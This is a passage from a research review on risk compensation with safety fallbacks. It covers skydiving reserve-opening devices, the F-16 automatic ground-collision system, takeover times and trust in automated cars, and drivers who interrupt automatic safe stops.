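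More frequent failures to open parachutes would be a more direct sign that skydivers relied on the device. Adding saves to deaths gives a rough count of these failures, which rose from about 11 a year in 1991–1993 to about 17 a year in 1996–1998. Risk compensation could explain the increase, but so could a rise in the number of jumps. The device may also have fired for some people who were about to open their parachutes and would have survived anyway.

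Most survivors don't describe relying on the device. Parachutist's *Malfunction, Malfunction, Malfunction*, a summary of accidents in 2017, reports that common causes were distraction, trouble finding the handle and physical problems. A jumper without an open parachute at 2,500 feet is about 13 seconds from the ground, not much longer than the ten seconds a car must give its driver to take over. Skydivers who counted on the device might not want to admit it, but many of those it saved were probably confused or unable to act, and no incentive would have helped them.

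Later figures make a constant total of deaths look implausible. By 2021, the United States Parachute Association had gone six years without a death in which no parachute opened, and seven without one in which it opened too low. USPA's *A Positive Direction* credits both activation devices and the practice of opening parachutes higher up, which makes jumpers less reliant on the device. Total deaths fell to nine in 2024, the first single-digit year since records began in 1961, although people were making more jumps, according to AVweb's *U.S. Skydiving Fatalities Reach Historic Low In 2024*. Landings have made up a growing share of incidents because their number has stayed fairly stable while other kinds declined, according to Parachutist's *The 2024 Non-Fatal Incident Summary Part One*. Skydiving still became much safer, even if the device made some jumpers more willing to take risks in the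 1990s.

### Fighter pilots and the automatic pull-up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a fallback for F-16 pilots who are about to fly into the ground. It takes control when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the impact, rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. To find that threshold, test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that pilots said the system never acted sooner than they would have. Lockheed Martin, the developer, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014 on its page *Auto GCAS*.

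Pilots at first fiercely resisted automatic collision avoidance because they did not want a computer to take over their aircraft, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017). Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found that the absence of false alarms did the most to earn their trust. But the researchers warned that pilots who expected the system to save them every time might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. That is a real possibility, since Koltai and colleagues report that the system's supporters had marketed it as an improvement for combat as well as safety.

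Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the study's first year. They concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy skepticism about it. They also found, unexpectedly, that one part of the display could change how pilots fly. Two arrows move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system will act. A pilot can use them to judge how much room is left and so fly closer to the ground than before.

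These accounts come from interviews, and pilots may not notice or report gradual changes in their own flying. Records of how close they came to the ground before and after they had the system would be stronger evidence. Still, pilots have good reasons not to wait for the system to act. Its sudden 5 g pull-up interrupts whatever they are doing, and its designers aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past crashes of this kind.

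Pilots can also become more careful when they have no fallback. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, one of 13 pilots recalled flying more conservatively in aircraft that could not recover from a spin. Another said disorientation felt more serious in a small private plane because it had no ejection handles.

### When the backup becomes the main signal

People can come to rely on a safety device without deliberately taking new risks. The aviation researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry observed in 1980 that an alert meant to back up a crew's monitoring can become the signal the crew waits for. For example, a pilot who is supposed to watch the altimeter starts to wait for the tone that warns that the plane is nearing its assigned altitude. The change is hard to spot because the pilot still levels off at the right height as long as the tone works.

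Many skydivers open their parachutes when an alarm in their helmet sounds, although Skydive Mag advises them to judge the altitude by eye and keep the alarm as a backup.

When people rely on an alarm instead of watching for danger themselves, they remove a layer of protection. Suppose a person who watches for danger misses it one time in 20, and an independent alarm fails one time in 100. Both will miss it only once in 2,000 times. If the person stops watching and waits for the alarm, danger goes unnoticed once in 100 times, or 20 times as often.

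A car that stops safely when its driver doesn't take over could shift the driver's attention in a similar way. The driver is supposed to act when the takeover request sounds. But a driver who has learned that the car brakes if he does nothing might start to treat the tones as advance notice and the braking as the real request. Even a prompt reaction to the braking would then be late, because the fallback would already have begun.

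### When people compensate

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury researcher James Hedlund described risk compensation as the idea that people "use up" extra safety through riskier actions. Vrolix lists Hedlund's four conditions for it. People must notice the safety measure, and it must affect them, for instance by making them feel safer or making a task easier. They must also have a motive to change their behavior and enough control over it to do so. If any of these conditions is missing, Hedlund expects no compensation.

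The conditions fit most of the evidence. Habitual belt wearers barely notice the belt and get no feedback from it until a crash, whereas drivers can feel better brakes every time they stop hard. Vrolix cites several studies, including Harless and Hoffer's from 2003, that found weaker compensation, or none, for equipment that reduces injuries than for equipment that prevents accidents. Fighter pilots know about their system and have considerable freedom, but they gain little by waiting for the pull-up. The arrows on their display are more tempting because they are always visible and help with something pilots may want to do anyway.

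Racing drivers meet all four conditions, since they know their cars well and win by taking risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety improvements in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a complete offset. Drivers responded even more strongly to changes that made an accident less likely to kill them. Protection against injury can therefore produce a large response if people are motivated enough to take risks.

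A trusted safe stop also meets the conditions rather well, but drivers who have never seen their car stop itself may not know that it can, so visibility should grow with experience. The effect is large because the stop removes most of the immediate danger of ignoring a request. Drivers have a motive to ignore a request whenever its tone interrupts a message or a film. They also have control, at least if no camera checks on them and nobody penalizes a missed request. A person using a coding agent has even more freedom and can see that the agent is only waiting.

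On these grounds, compensation should be more likely for a safe stop than for a seat belt. However, Hedlund's conditions can't be used to calculate how much more likely, and it is easy to decide after the fact that a condition was met or missing. They also leave out how unpleasant the fallback is, which could matter because a driver whose car has stopped in a motorway lane with traffic coming up behind may be frightened enough to answer the next request at once.

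### The usual size of the offset

People usually offset only part of a safety device's benefit by taking more risks, and often only a small part. Car occupants kept most of the benefit of seat belts, and in reanalyses of Peltzman's data, the losses to other road users were well below the gains. Some reviewers consider the evidence for any substantial offset weak, partly because drivers often do not know how much safer a new rule has made them. Complete offsets are rare outside special groups such as racing drivers, and Peltzman's finding of a complete offset has not held up.

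People can become considerably less attentive even when the offset is small, because offsets measure harm and a good fallback keeps the harm from each lapse low. In the earlier model of the driver whose car can stop itself, an offset of only 25% would mean that he went from answering 80% of requests to answering 65%.

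## Takeover times and how urgent the request seems

If an automatic safe stop makes drivers less careful, they should take longer to answer a takeover request. Researchers have published hundreds of takeover times, and drivers do tend to respond more slowly when waiting seems harmless. But waiting can seem harmless because there is plenty of time left, even to a driver who has never heard of an automatic stop. Most experiments have varied the time available, not what drivers believed would happen if they did nothing.

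### How researchers measure takeover time

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and plays a game on a tablet while the car drives itself along a motorway. After a few minutes, the car sounds a takeover request because two crashed cars are blocking the lane ahead. At 120 km/h, a time budget of seven seconds means the crashed cars are about 230 metres away. The simulator records every movement of the pedals and the steering wheel.

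Laboratories don't agree on what counts as taking over. Many use the usual thresholds for steering and braking, but some accept any input, however small, and others count the press of a button. A difference of a tenth of a second between two studies may therefore come only from their different definitions.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. One of the fastest groups, at 0.87 seconds, had only to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown.

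Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues note that people may feel less at risk in a simulator and so have less reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four car manufacturers reported, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. Real danger may explain why these drivers were faster, but they may also have been test drivers who were already watching the road.

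The average takeover time is a poor guide to how slow the slowest drivers are, and they are the most likely to crash. Groups with longer average takeover times also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. So something that slows the average driver by a second probably slows some drivers by much more.

### Drivers take longer when they have longer

Zhang and colleagues sorted the situations by urgency. In highly urgent ones, the car would hit something within about eight seconds, or the experimenters had told participants to react as fast as they could. In the least urgent ones, no collision was expected, or participants had at least 15 seconds to avoid one. Average takeover times were 2.25 seconds under high urgency, 3.03 under medium and 3.95 under low.

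These averages come from different studies, which differed in their simulators, tasks and participants. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, a typical urgent takeover took 2.15 seconds and the same takeover with low urgency took 3.43 seconds. Experiments that tested a short and a long time budget on otherwise identical takeovers also found a difference, averaging 1.35 seconds. The effect of urgency therefore probably doesn't come from differences between the studies.

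To explain it, Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from Summala's work on braking in ordinary cars, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to respond. Summala pointed out that "it is not always necessary to react as soon as possible". Drivers with 20 seconds to spare can check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel.

The results for age fit this explanation. Six experiments that compared age groups, including one with average ages of 23 and 67, found no clear difference in takeover times. If ability determined takeover times, older drivers should have taken over later, because their reflexes are slower. They may have hurried more, or they may have been less absorbed in their game.

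Takeover time also depends on how quickly the driver is able to respond. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, about as much as a longer time budget did. Part of that delay is purely physical, because the driver has to put the device down and move both arms. A driver slowed by holding a phone may therefore be just as motivated as one whose hands are free.

The way researchers average takeover times can also exaggerate the effect of a longer budget. A driver who doesn't respond before the budget runs out has no takeover time, so studies leave that driver out of the average. Suppose ten drivers would take 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, however much time they had. Raising the budget from 7 seconds to 12 would add the two slowest drivers to the average and increase it from 4 seconds to 5.

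### How much of the extra time drivers use

Drivers given more time to take over use only a small part of the extra time. The effect looks larger when averages from different experiments are compared. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a three-second time budget, 2.05 with four, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven. Across that range, takeover time rises by almost half a second for each extra second available, but comparisons within a single experiment usually show a weaker effect.

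Liang and colleagues list results from experiments that tested several time budgets. The table shows six of these experiments, by Gold; Clark and Feng; Dogan; Huang and Pitts; Shahini; and Wu, most of them with colleagues.

| Experiment | Time budgets tested (seconds) | Mean takeover times (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold (2013) | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| Clark and Feng (2017) | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
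| Dogan (2021) | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| Huang and Pitts (2022) | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| Shahini (2023) | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Wu (2024) | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

In Gold's experiment, drivers took about 0.4 seconds longer to take over for each additional second they were given. In the other five experiments, they took between 0 and 0.13 seconds longer. Wu's longest time budget was 12 seconds longer than the shortest, and drivers took one second longer with it. They were slightly faster with 15 seconds than with 11.

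An experiment by Wan and Wu tested much longer time budgets, ranging from 3 to 60 seconds, and takeover times still stayed between roughly two and three seconds. That is hard to reconcile with the group that had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds. The countdown may explain much of the difference. Drivers who hear only a warning tone don't know how long they have, so most act at once, while drivers who can see 50 seconds on a display know they can finish what they are doing. The two experiments probably differed in other ways too. But if this explanation is right, slow responses depend more on whether drivers know it is safe to wait than on how safe it is.

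### Requests that start gently

Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, found that the wording of a request had an even larger effect. Each of 25 drivers spent 90 minutes in a prototype car on a test track, with a tablet to use as they liked. Two of the three requests each driver received were imminent alerts, which told the driver to turn off the automation immediately while the car started to brake. One came as a box appeared on the road ahead, and the other with nothing in the way.

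The remaining request was an alert with four phases. It began with a short tone, a message to prepare for manual control and a countdown. A voice then asked the driver to turn off the automation. Next, an orange warning repeated this more firmly. In the last phase, a red warning appeared and the car began to brake.

How quickly drivers took control depended on how urgent the request seemed. They took control 2.1 seconds after the imminent alert with the box, 2.3 seconds after the one without it, and 17.0 seconds after the start of the staged alert. The box made almost no difference, perhaps because it was still ten seconds away when the alert sounded.

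The message asked drivers to prepare, and Blanco and colleagues point out that they may simply have been following instructions, so the 17 seconds aren't evidence of carelessness. Drivers had also watched a video of all four phases, so they knew that stronger warnings would follow. Everyone took over before the third phase. Still, Blanco and colleagues saw some drivers put their own task ahead of the car's request, and thought these drivers may have felt obliged to finish it first.

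In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator with 20 drivers. As the car approached its motorway exit, it gave informational, cautionary and imminent alerts in turn, each lasting ten seconds. Some drivers took over after an average of 7.6 seconds, the largest group after 22.4 seconds, and one driver after 31.6 seconds.

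Takeover times in the largest group varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.85 seconds. The imminent alert began at 20 seconds, and these drivers took over about 2.4 seconds later, almost as fast as Blanco's drivers responded to theirs. They had evidently treated the earlier 20 seconds of warnings as advance notice. Pilots do much the same when they stop watching the altimeter and wait for the tone. The drivers also had a reason to keep playing a trivia game, because the experimenters had promised $15 to anyone who scored 100 points.

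People can also respond slowly to a gentle alert because they don't notice it. In another of Blanco's experiments, drivers of a Level 2 car took 6.3 seconds to respond to a yellow light (the cautionary alert) and 2.9 seconds to respond to a red one (the imminent alert). Some missed the yellow light completely. When the seat vibrated as well, drivers took over in about 1.3 seconds and responded equally fast to both alerts. If they had been slow because yellow seemed unimportant, the vibration should not have removed the whole difference, so they probably didn't notice the light because they were looking at their tablets.

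### What drivers do with the extra seconds

A driver who takes over quickly may not be ready to drive. Zhang and colleagues mention several experiments in which drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. They also found that other traffic made drivers about half a second slower. That delay is worthwhile if the driver is checking the next lane for a car before swerving into it.

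Yao (2021), in *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared two kinds of takeover request with 32 drivers in a simulator at the University of Tsukuba. For half of them, the automation switched off at the moment of the request, as if it had failed. For the others, it kept driving for up to seven seconds. Drivers responded much faster after the sudden failure, but they drove worse. They braked about as hard as the other group but turned the wheel further, and the car swung more sharply sideways.

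In a later experiment, Yao trained drivers to respond to a request by calming down and looking around carefully before taking over. Trained drivers steered less sharply and kept their position in the lane slightly better.

Even the slower drivers in these experiments may have taken over too early. Schwarz and colleagues tracked where people looked and how they steered after taking control, which takeover time doesn't measure. Apart from the motorway exit, drivers took over in 4.1 seconds on average, but many needed more than 20 seconds to look at the road normally again, and their steering could remain unsettled for up to 30 seconds. So for 15 to 25 seconds after taking over, a driver might not have been able to deal with a new danger.

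Longer time budgets help at first because they let drivers understand the road before they act. Liang and colleagues propose that the benefit then peaks and slowly declines. Once drivers have seen what they need to, more time cannot make them much safer but can make the takeover tedious and inefficient. Drivers may also become less engaged, or grow complacent because the requests always come so early.

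The falling side of this curve is a hypothesis that Liang and colleagues drew from a qualitative reading of the literature, and they recommend experiments to measure it. They count comfort and efficiency as part of a good outcome and expect safety to remain high after the peak, so the decline need not mean more crashes. The decline also depends on who is driving. In one study they cite, elderly drivers preferred a takeover time of 45 seconds to one of 15.

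Liang and colleagues want cars to predict how long each driver will need to take over and add a buffer. In the experiments they reviewed, the recommended time budgets left an average of six seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They also foresee a legal problem with very generous budgets. After a crash, the manufacturer could argue that the driver had ignored a request with ample time to respond, and the driver could reply that the car's routinely early requests had encouraged complacency.

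### Cars that brake to buy time

A car can also give the driver more time after the request by slowing down. *Safety Compensation for Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Yao, An and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the Tsukuba simulator. The "safety compensation" in the title is automatic braking, not a change in how careful drivers are. Sixteen drivers travelled at 80 km/h and received a request seven seconds before a fog bank, a fork in the road or a closed lane. Each driver met all three situations twice, once with automatic braking after the request and once without.

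Takeover times were practically the same with and without braking, although a sample of 16 drivers could easily have missed a small difference. The researchers had expected the braking to make drivers respond sooner. Under risk compensation, one might instead expect drivers to respond later, since a car that is already slowing down leaves them less to worry about.

When drivers took over, they had more time left before reaching the closed lane, and they braked less themselves. Much of this follows from the lower speed. The car slowed at 1.11 m/s², so a driver who took over after three seconds would have about five seconds left, compared with four in a car that kept its speed. But drivers also handled the closed lane more smoothly, with less sideways acceleration.

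The experiment comes close to a test of risk compensation, because the car braked to reduce the danger while the request was unanswered. However, many drivers said they had not felt the braking. It was gentle, at little more than a quarter of the deceleration that Regulation No. 157 allows, and the simulator could not reproduce the feel of it. The drivers may have kept the full benefit of the braking because they did not notice it, or because they would not have compensated anyway, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Drivers would be much more likely to notice a car braking to a standstill.

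### More time is not the same as a safe stop

The experiments on urgency show that drivers adjust how quickly they respond to suit the situation, which risk compensation requires. If takeover times had been the same whatever the urgency, a safe stop probably wouldn't change them either. But the experiments support risk compensation only indirectly, because a longer time budget makes it safer to respond slowly, while a safe stop makes it safe not to respond at all.

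In the earlier model without a fallback, a driver who fails to take over loses 8 units. If the car requests a takeover 30 seconds before the roadworks instead of seven, the driver can wait longer without losing anything, but he still has reason to take over before the time runs out, because he loses 8 if he never responds. A safe stop reduces that loss to 2. Ignoring the request altogether is a different decision from delaying a response, and experiments on time budgets hardly test it.

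Urgent requests are also often louder or brighter than gentle ones, they may come with a visible obstacle, and the experimenter may have asked for a fast reaction. Any of these differences could shorten takeover times without the driver considering the consequences of a delay.

None of the experiments described above varied drivers' knowledge or experience of safe stops. Zhang and colleagues recorded 18 features of each study, including the driver's age, the kind of alert and whether the driver was holding a device, but not whether the car would stop by itself or whether drivers thought it would. Even their 520 takeover times therefore can't show whether expecting a safe stop changes how quickly drivers respond. Experiments that manipulate drivers' trust are more relevant, but drivers can trust the car to drive well without knowing what it does if they ignore its request.

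The simulator study by Schwarz and colleagues included an automated fallback but did not test whether it affected how quickly drivers took over. If a driver had not taken over within a set interval, the car would have slowed down and pulled over to the side of the motorway. Knowing this might tempt someone to finish a trivia question first. But the experimenters did not tell the 20 participants about the fallback, and nobody saw it work because every driver took over before it was needed. Knowledge of it therefore can't explain the 22 seconds that many drivers took before the motorway exit. Some may have guessed that the car would do something sensible, but Schwarz and colleagues did not ask.

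In a more recent experiment, the car did stop if the driver failed to respond. For *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) had 24 people sleep in a simulator while the car drove, then woke them with a takeover request. A voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds, and if they hadn't taken over by then, the car came to a standstill. People woken from light sleep took longer to take over, and those woken from deeper sleep made more driving errors. Because the fallback was the same on every drive, the experiment measured how sleep affects takeovers but couldn't measure the effect of the stop. The announcement also probably did little to encourage people to rely on the stop, since it mentioned only the automation switching off.

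Telling half the drivers about the stop would be easy, but letting them experience it would also give them practice at responding to requests. In Zhang's collection, drivers responded about a second faster to their second request than to their first. A driver who has watched the car stop itself has already heard one request, so the effect of practice could hide any tendency to relax. The comparison group would need the same number of earlier requests without seeing a stop.

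The experiment would also need far more than 20 drivers. Takeover times in Schwarz's shorter events had a standard deviation of about one second, so an 80% chance of detecting a half-second difference between two groups would require roughly 70 drivers in each. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so drivers without a safe stop may feel almost as protected as those with one.

### Drivers who never respond

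A driver who lets the car stop would be the strongest sign of reliance on a safe stop, but takeover times can't show this. Zhang and colleagues report that some drivers in earlier experiments never reacted, and that the published averages leave them out. A study could therefore find that a safe stop had no effect on the average takeover time even if it led one driver in ten to ignore the request.

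Few studies in this literature count such drivers. Blanco and colleagues did so in an experiment where a Level 2 car unexpectedly drifted out of its lane while the driver was busy with a tablet. The experimenter had to tell 1 of 54 drivers to take control when there was an alert, and 23 of 49 when there was none. Because the alert made such a large difference, most of the 23 had probably failed to notice the drift, rather than relying on the car to correct it.

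In Schwarz's study, the car never had to pull over. But even if none of 20 drivers fails to respond, the true rate of non-response could be as high as about 14%. Volunteers also know that somebody is watching and that they are there to respond to the car. Tomzig's participants had explicit instructions to take over as soon as possible. A commuter alone in the car has no such instructions, and may have learned over many trips what happens if he does nothing.

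People can become slower to respond with experience when a signal has no consequences. Blanco and colleagues also tested prompts that reminded drivers to watch the road when they had looked away for too long. Drivers took 2.4 seconds to respond in the first hour and 3.0 seconds in the second and third. Nothing was wrong with the car when these prompts appeared, and habituation usually starts with signals like that. By contrast, the drivers in Zhang's collection who became faster with practice were mostly answering requests that required them to take over. A driver whose car often stops safely after an unanswered request has some of both experiences, since the request is genuine but ignoring it does him little harm.

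## Trust, missed responses and drivers who interrupt the safe stop

Takeover time measures only the end of a process that starts before the first drive, when a salesperson or manual tells the driver what the car can do. The driver forms an expectation of what it will do when something goes wrong. Drivers who expect the car to manage on its own look at the road less. They may then notice a problem late, or notice it in time but wait for the car to handle it. Drivers who doubt the car may interrupt a stop that would have kept them safe.

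### What drivers hear about the car

In an experiment published in 2018, Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave 40 people one of two introductions to the same simulated Level 3 car, one meant to raise trust and the other to lower it. During a 17-minute motorway drive, people who reported more trust looked less at the road and the instruments, and more at a task unrelated to driving. The same was true of the group given the trust-raising introduction.

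At one point, the drivers had to take over to avoid a collision. The high-trust group did so 1,154 milliseconds later on average than the low-trust group, and at the closest point had 933 milliseconds less to spare. Six people in the high-trust group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the low-trust group did. If the groups were equally large, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 50.

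However, drivers could see the obstacle before the car requested a takeover, so someone who glanced up in time could start preparing early. The experiment therefore tested both how well people monitored the road and how they responded to the request. Fewer glances at the road may explain much of the extra second.

One result is hard to reconcile with the others. In two situations where taking over was optional, the high-trust group had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the car, according to the published summary. One would expect people who trust a car to leave it alone. The groups may be reversed in the summary, so this figure is weak evidence about interference in either direction.

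Ichinose, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *To Explore driver's behavioral adaptations in providing information about minimal risk maneuver*, came closer to isolating risk compensation by telling only some drivers that their Level 3 car could perform a minimal risk maneuver. The two groups' behavior did not differ significantly, although some drivers may have adapted to the information.

Karakaya describes a 2022 paper by the same researchers, possibly about the same experiment. The car announced twice that it was approaching roadworks it could not handle, then gave drivers ten seconds to take over. Everyone took over in time, but 3 of the 14 drivers who knew about the safe stop then hit another car or the roadworks, compared with 1 of the 14 who did not know about it. The researchers thought this was because the informed drivers were less ready, mentally and physically.

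Risk compensation might look like this if it made drivers' responses careless instead of late. But with so few drivers, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about six times in ten. If the true crash rates were 1 in 14 and 3 in 14, the researchers would have needed roughly 90 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The simulated car also could not perform the stop, so the experiment tested what people do when they have heard of a fallback and provides little evidence about people who have come to rely on one.

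### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to act if they expect the car to deal with whatever is there. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology studied this in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), with 76 drivers on a test track near Gothenburg. An experimenter in the back seat simulated a highly reliable Level 2 system, which followed a car in front at up to 70 km/h. The drivers knew they had to supervise the system and had been told that its limitations included objects in the lane.

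After 30 uneventful minutes, the car in front swerved aside and revealed a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The object had been briefly visible from the top of a rise, when it was about 11 seconds ahead. The automation did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. All but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never started to steer. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them said they had expected the car to act.

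The drivers also rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. Both groups showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, but the typical low-trust driver steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. Most of the delay therefore came after drivers had noticed that something was wrong.

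Because the drivers rated their trust after the event, the ratings may partly reflect what happened. A driver who has just steered around a garbage bag can easily conclude that they never trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. The drivers' behavior before the event is less open to this objection. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the previous 30 minutes, and drivers who reacted slowly to reminders to look up were also more likely to crash.

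Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with this rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. The rule kept drivers' hands on the wheel but did not change their belief that the car would act.

These crashes resemble risk compensation, but the drivers relied on protection that did not exist, unlike a driver who correctly believes that the car will stop. Many of those who crashed apparently gave more weight to half an hour of good driving by the car than to the instructions, although that half hour had not tested how the car would respond to an object in its lane.

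### A clear request changes the outcome

*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports the Gothenburg researchers' repeat of the test with a car that requested help. A hidden driver simulated a system that needed no supervision, so people could read or use a phone while it was on. The car requested a takeover either 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach the inflatable car. Drivers had six seconds to switch off the automation by pressing two buttons, and a shrinking bar on the display showed the time left. A voice then told them to drive.

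All 33 drivers who received a request avoided the inflatable car, as did 15 others who drove with adaptive cruise control. In the earlier tests, 8 of the 30 drivers who met an inflatable car hit it. With either timing, drivers took a similar time to look up, put their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation. But drivers who received the earlier request began braking sooner, before the car in front had moved aside.

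The request did more than attract attention. Drivers in the first experiment had mostly been looking at the road already, but many thought the car would handle the object. Drivers in the second had deliberately taken back control before the object came into full view, so they could hardly expect the car to steer around it. Pipkorn's thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), concludes that a clear and timely request makes drivers understand that they are responsible again. She argues that engineers should design the two kinds of automation separately, because what is unsafe in one may be safe in the other.

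None of the 33 drivers crashed, which is encouraging, but the true crash rate could still be as high as about 9%. The participants worked for Volvo and had been told to be ready to resume driving at any time. The experimenters also did not vary what drivers thought would happen if they let the six seconds run out. A driver who has switched off the automation may still be distracted. Pipkorn found that for up to 15 seconds after a request, people in traffic on public roads looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving.

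### Drivers who would not let the car stop

Drivers can also create danger by doing too much, and Karakaya found many who did. He first showed 49 people videos of an automated car whose lane was blocked by a broken-down vehicle and asked them what the car should do. In one scene, the car was in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway, next to an empty shoulder. Of the viewers, 51% thought it safest to move left, 37% preferred to move right and stop on the shoulder, and only 12% chose to stop in the lane.

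But when he asked where the car should end up, 59% chose the shoulder. Many people apparently wanted the car to finish on the right but thought it safest to steer left. They may have imagined several maneuvers in a row. Across the whole survey, however, 57% said they would want to take over after the first maneuver, in which case the car might never reach the shoulder.

Karakaya then put 56 drivers in a moving simulator. Their car drove at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane while they did a distracting task on a handheld screen. When a broken-down vehicle appeared 200 metres ahead, the car beeped twice and a voice announced what the car would do. The announcement took about three seconds and did not ask the driver to take over. The car then began to stop, in its lane on one occasion and on the shoulder on the other.

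The drivers had good reason to expect the automatic stop, because they had experienced one during a training drive and Karakaya had corrected any misunderstandings about the messages. The simulated car made no errors, so a driver who did nothing would have come to a safe standstill.

Half of the drivers could switch off the automation by braking, accelerating or pressing a button. For the other half, Karakaya disabled the pedals, and the steering wheel strongly resisted any attempt to change course.

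| | Controls working (28 drivers) | Controls blocked (28 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened during the stop in the lane | 14 | 11 |
| Intervened during the stop on the shoulder | 13 | 10 |
| Intervened at least once | 20 | 16 |
| Accidents | 1 | 3 |
| Other dangerous situations | 3 | 2 |

Of the 56 drivers, 36 (64%) intervened at least once. Nearly all of them steered left into the middle lane, where other cars were approaching from behind at 108 km/h. Nobody hit the broken-down vehicle. The four accidents happened because drivers moved into the path of traffic they had not noticed, and all four would have been avoided if the drivers had not intervened.

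### Disagreement is not the same as distrust

Of the reasons drivers gave for intervening, 67% were disagreement with the maneuver and only 13% were distrust of the automation. Drivers can trust the car to stop as announced and still disagree with the decision to stop.

The mismatch is clearer for the shoulder stop, which most people in the video survey had wanted but drivers interrupted almost as often as the stop in the lane. The drivers seem to have wanted to get past the obstacle and continue their journey. Karakaya suggests that German traffic law may have contributed, because it allows driving on the shoulder only after an accident or in an emergency, and the drivers may not have considered the situation serious enough. Even after the car had stopped, most pulled out slowly into the middle lane, although they could have passed the obstacle on the shoulder.

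Another of Karakaya's experiments supports the drivers who disliked stopping in the lane. In it, 35 people drove behind or beside automated cars that met an obstacle. They coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder, less well when it swerved left to imitate a driver's intervention, and worst when it stopped in its lane. A driver who refuses to stop in a live lane may therefore make things easier for the traffic behind, but at the risk of hitting a car in the next lane.

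The drivers who let the car stop were not necessarily relying on it either. Of the reasons they gave, 32% were that the on-screen task had distracted them too much and 28% were that they had not had time to decide. Karakaya lists trust in the automation as another main reason. Only drivers who had deliberately let the car handle the situation would show risk compensation.

### Why blocking the controls did not remove the danger

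Blocking the driver's inputs until the car has stopped could prevent accidents caused by interventions, but in Karakaya's experiment this failed, partly because the steering wheel remained connected. Determined drivers overcame the wheel's resistance and forced the car into the middle lane, where they could neither brake nor accelerate to avoid other traffic.

Three of the four accidents happened in this group. That is too few to show that partial blocking is worse than none, but the experiment gives no evidence that it is better. Partial blocking also did not significantly reduce the number of drivers who intervened. They could not have known that their inputs would have little effect until they were already pulling on the wheel.

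A complete block would have to disconnect the steering wheel as well as both pedals, which requires steering by wire. The car would also have to assess the situation correctly, but when it has reached its limits, it may not reliably determine whether the driver has seen something it hasn't detected. Karakaya therefore recommends blocking mainly when the lane to the left is occupied. If that lane is free, the car should notify the driver and allow at least five seconds for a takeover.

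Better information helped more than force. In a follow-up with 36 drivers, Karakaya compared two displays that projected the car's planned path onto the view of the road, one of which also recommended an action. About 73% of drivers still intervened at least once, so the recommendation did not persuade them to leave the car alone. But when the middle lane was occupied, the share who tried to pass on the left fell from 70% to 21%, and more drivers stopped on the shoulder. Accidents and dangerous situations became less common but did not disappear.

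### Drivers who left the car alone

Drivers do not always interfere with an automated maneuver. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), a study by researchers from Virginia Tech and Ford, a car approached a cardboard box on a test track at 45 mph (72 km/h), then either braked or swerved around it. Only 2 of 34 drivers intervened, and both did so safely. In a simulator experiment the paper cites, drivers interrupted sharp automatic braking 16% to 26% of the time.

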